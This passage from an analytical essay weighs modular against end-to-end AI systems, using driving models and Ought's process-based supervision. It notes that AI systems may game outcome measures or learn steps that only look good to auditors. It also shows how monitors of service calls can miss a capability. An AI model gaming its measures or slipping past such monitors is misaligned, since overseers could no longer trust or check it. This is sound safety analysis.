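| Its test results stay valid in the assembly | Stand-alone use, a stable interface and little co-adaptation | The component's own tests, on the inputs it now receives, and the behaviour of the whole system |
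| Developers can remove it | Containment, in the sense that the capability goes with it, and a remainder that works alone | The removed capability, before and after retraining, and the abilities that should remain |

Drexler's argument for missing knowledge starts from the sound principle that information absent from a system's inputs during both training and use will be absent from its outputs, unless the system can infer it. A component also can't pass on information it doesn't have, however it encodes its messages. But when components are trained jointly, gradients computed from other components' data also change this component's parameters and can carry information into it. A developer therefore has to track everything that contributes to the component's updates, not just the data it receives directly.

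Drexler also expects that, under appropriate optimization pressures, a system trained with access to an efficient outside resource won't develop the same ability itself. This looks doubtful as a general rule. Subramanian and colleagues' flexible "count" module learned to find objects even though the network already had a module for that, and Csordás and colleagues' networks learned addition twice. Drexler's conditions matter, since a resource may be inefficient or hard to reach. For example, the planner that began to answer questions itself had been paired with a weak solver. But a developer can't infer that one component lacks an ability merely because another provides it.

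Drexler suggests checking messages that people can't read by training another network to extract a particular kind of information from them. If it succeeds, the information is there, though the receiver may not use it. Failure is weaker evidence that the information is absent, because a better network might succeed. Drexler limits the method to representations that are not adversarially opaque. Readable messages need checking too, because concept leakage can occur even when no gradient passes from the receiver to the sender.

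Another proposal is to monitor which services a system calls. If a system that organizes food production calls services for preparing and delivering food, there is no cause for concern, but a call to a service for synthesizing neurotoxins could trigger a warning. The warning depends on the system having to call that particular service. If a general chemistry service can also work out the synthesis, or the food system can do so itself, the monitor will not detect it.

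Drexler argues that developers can test components such as vision or motion planning thoroughly and reuse them in new systems. But joint training changes a component's weights, so the earlier tests were of a different version. Freezing the weights doesn't guarantee that the test results still apply, because the component may receive unfamiliar inputs in the new system, as the frozen adapters of Molavi and colleagues probably did.

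Removal has the strongest experimental support, mainly from GRAM, which limits joint training on restricted text. No comparable test exists for EMO's jointly trained groups of experts.

### Driving systems as a test

Self-driving cars are a useful test of Shah's claim about performance because some systems are trained jointly but keep named outputs for perception and planning. UniAD, an influential 2023 research system, put the whole driving task into one network. According to *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024), its perception and prediction modules are connected by learned signals called task queries, and a planner uses what the modules extract. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls UniAD a conceptual turning point because it optimized the earlier tasks to support the final plan rather than as independent goals.

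The named outputs keep their names because each has its own loss. *UniTeD* (2026), a newer system, trains everything on the sum

$$L_{\text{total}} = \lambda_{\text{det}}L_{\text{det}} + \lambda_{\text{mot}}L_{\text{mot}} + \lambda_{\text{map}}L_{\text{map}} + \lambda_{\text{plan}}L_{\text{plan}}$$

where the four losses score the detection of objects, the prediction of their motion, the map and the car's plan, and each $\lambda$ sets how much that task counts. The loss on detection pulls the detected objects toward the truth. However, shared parameters have to serve all four tasks, so training can give up some accuracy on one for a gain on another.

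In *Divide and Merge*, Shen, Taş and colleagues (2025) measured such a trade-off in UniAD. They trained the model in two stages and compared its perception before and after the second stage, which adds motion prediction and planning.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection score | 0.497 | 0.491 |
| Tracking score | 0.374 | 0.354 |
| Identity switches in tracking (lower is better) | 816 | 1,381 |
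| Lane mapping score | 0.293 | 0.312 |

An identity switch occurs when the tracker mixes up which object is which. These errors rose by 69%, so an engineer who relied on the first-stage tests would have underestimated them. The engineer would also have underestimated how well the finished system maps lanes. The tracker still tracked objects, so the third safety property can fail even when a module keeps its function. However, in SparseDrive, another system, the tracking score fell by a similar amount but identity switches became rarer.

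Shen and colleagues attribute the decline to features that have to describe both what an object is and how it moves. Their alternative learns the two separately. The two parts exchange reference positions, but no gradient passes through the exchange. UniAD's tracking score then fell only from 0.394 to 0.393 between the stages, and they report better planning. But the new design also lets the object and map modules share more information, so blocking the gradients may not account for all of the improvement.

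Other results support Shah more directly. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) introduced a system that dispenses with much of UniAD's modular structure. Its rate of collisions within three seconds was 0.43%, compared with 0.71% for UniAD, and it ran 3.4 times as fast. This comparison was open-loop, meaning that the researchers compared each system's plans with recorded drives and no car acted on the plans. Such tests can be misleading because, as Shen and colleagues note, models given only the car's own past motion have beaten models with sensors in them. The less modular system also did much better than VAD, another jointly trained system, in a closed-loop simulation, where the car's actions affect what happens next.

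Yet full joint training is not always best, even for performance. *Unified Prediction and Planning via Conflict-Aware Disjoint Parameter Training* (2026) divided the losses of the driving model HiP-AD into a perception group and a planning group, trained separate parameters on each, and merged the results. It reported improvements in both open-loop and closed-loop tests. The outcome is still one integrated model, so it doesn't support building a collection of separate services instead. Like the mixed results on knowledge insulation in robots, it suggests that a model can be integrated without letting gradients flow through it unrestricted.

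Companies have been moving toward larger, jointly trained models. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, as saying that Tesla used to prefer explicit modules because they were easier to debug, but found human values very difficult to codify. Tesla switched to an end-to-end design. Wayve, a British startup, trained a single foundation model for the entire driving task.

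The robotaxi company Waymo combines separate modules with end-to-end training. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes modules that communicate through learned vectors, with gradients passing through the whole model during training. The model also produces explicit descriptions of objects, their attributes and the road layout, which Waymo uses for safety checks, simulation and training feedback. Dragomir Anguelov, a Waymo researcher, told an interviewer that a network can have modules and still train end to end, and that there was no consensus on whether one component would be better than a few.

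By August 2026, after more than 200 million driverless miles, Waymo had rejected both a collection of many small specialist modules and a single end-to-end model. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that the small modules become unmaintainable at scale and that fewer, larger models work better. It also rejects a single black box, and describes a separate AI system that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, says that pure end-to-end systems could not meet its safety bar at its scale of operation. Waymo gave no figures for that comparison. Axios also points out that the safety standards Waymo favours would reward its own head start.

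So far, driving fits Shah's forecast that large, integrated models would displace collections of small, specialized ones, but Waymo kept some structure because it has to show that its cars are safe. Understanding AI argues that engineers can test Waymo's sensor module by comparing the objects it reports with the objects present. This is an advantage, but the test doesn't establish that the planning module relies on the reported objects, because that module also receives learned vectors.

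The separate safety layer is probably a better safeguard, since it can reject a dangerous path regardless of why the model chose it. But its independence may be limited, because the driving model also generates signals for validating its own trajectories. The car runs a smaller model trained to reproduce a larger model's abilities, so engineers would have to repeat on the smaller model any component tests they had run only on the larger one.

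### Supervising the steps instead of the outcome

If joint training weakens the parts' roles, developers can train the parts separately. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organization Ought make a broader case for this in *The spectrum* (2022). They distinguish outcome-based systems, which learn end to end from final results, from process-based systems, which follow a human-understandable plan and learn from direct supervision of each step.

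MuZero, a program that plays chess and Go, illustrates a problem with training for outcomes. One of its networks represents the current position, another predicts the next state, and a third predicts good moves and the likely result. All three train together to produce good moves, so the second network needn't represent the game in a way that makes sense to people, even though it looks like a model of the game.

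A process-based system for reviewing medical research might instead search for papers, check whether each is a randomized trial, assess the risk of bias and then combine the evidence. People could train and judge each step separately. Stuhlmüller and Byun prefer this approach because it works for questions such as long-range forecasts, where nobody can wait for the outcome, and because it avoids rewarding an AI system for gaming an outcome measure. They place CAIS between process-based and outcome-based systems, because its services have clear roles but each may learn its job from outcomes.

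Ought concedes much of Shah's point about performance. Developers could almost always do better on any one metric by training the whole system end to end, but this soon makes the components impossible to interpret in isolation. Stuhlmüller and Byun hope that an advanced process-based system could resist the pressure to train end to end by reviewing proposed changes to itself and rejecting those that make a component's role less clear. They admit that this assumes a fairly clear distinction between components that have their own role and those that don't.

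A stronger objection is that supervising steps could sacrifice too much performance. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, examines a version of this supervision described by the writer Holden Karnofsky, in which people judge each proposed step before the AI system carries it out and the consequences are not used for training. The system therefore learns to propose steps that look good to an auditor, whether or not they advance the project. It will tend to avoid steps whose value depends on a lot of context, unless the auditors are willing to redo much of the work themselves. The essay predicts a very large loss of performance for highly capable AI, but allows that the systems of its time might lose nothing or even perform better.

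That claim rests on argument rather than measurement, and Ought's version works differently, partly by limiting how much hidden computation each component does. According to the essay, such limits could make a system safer, but the system probably couldn't then do much useful work. Experiments on smaller systems gave mixed results. Supervising the named modules directly didn't lower accuracy, but training the planning agents of Zhao and colleagues separately lowered it greatly. The loss of accuracy seems to depend on whether the designer knows what each part should do and whether the parts must learn to coordinate.

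Supervising each step would help most with keeping the messages between components readable and the tests of each component valid. It does much less to limit what each component knows or to ensure that removing a component removes its skill from the system, especially if every component starts as a copy of the same language model. In the medical example, developers could train one copy to search for papers and another to assess bias, and each might still be able to do the other's job.
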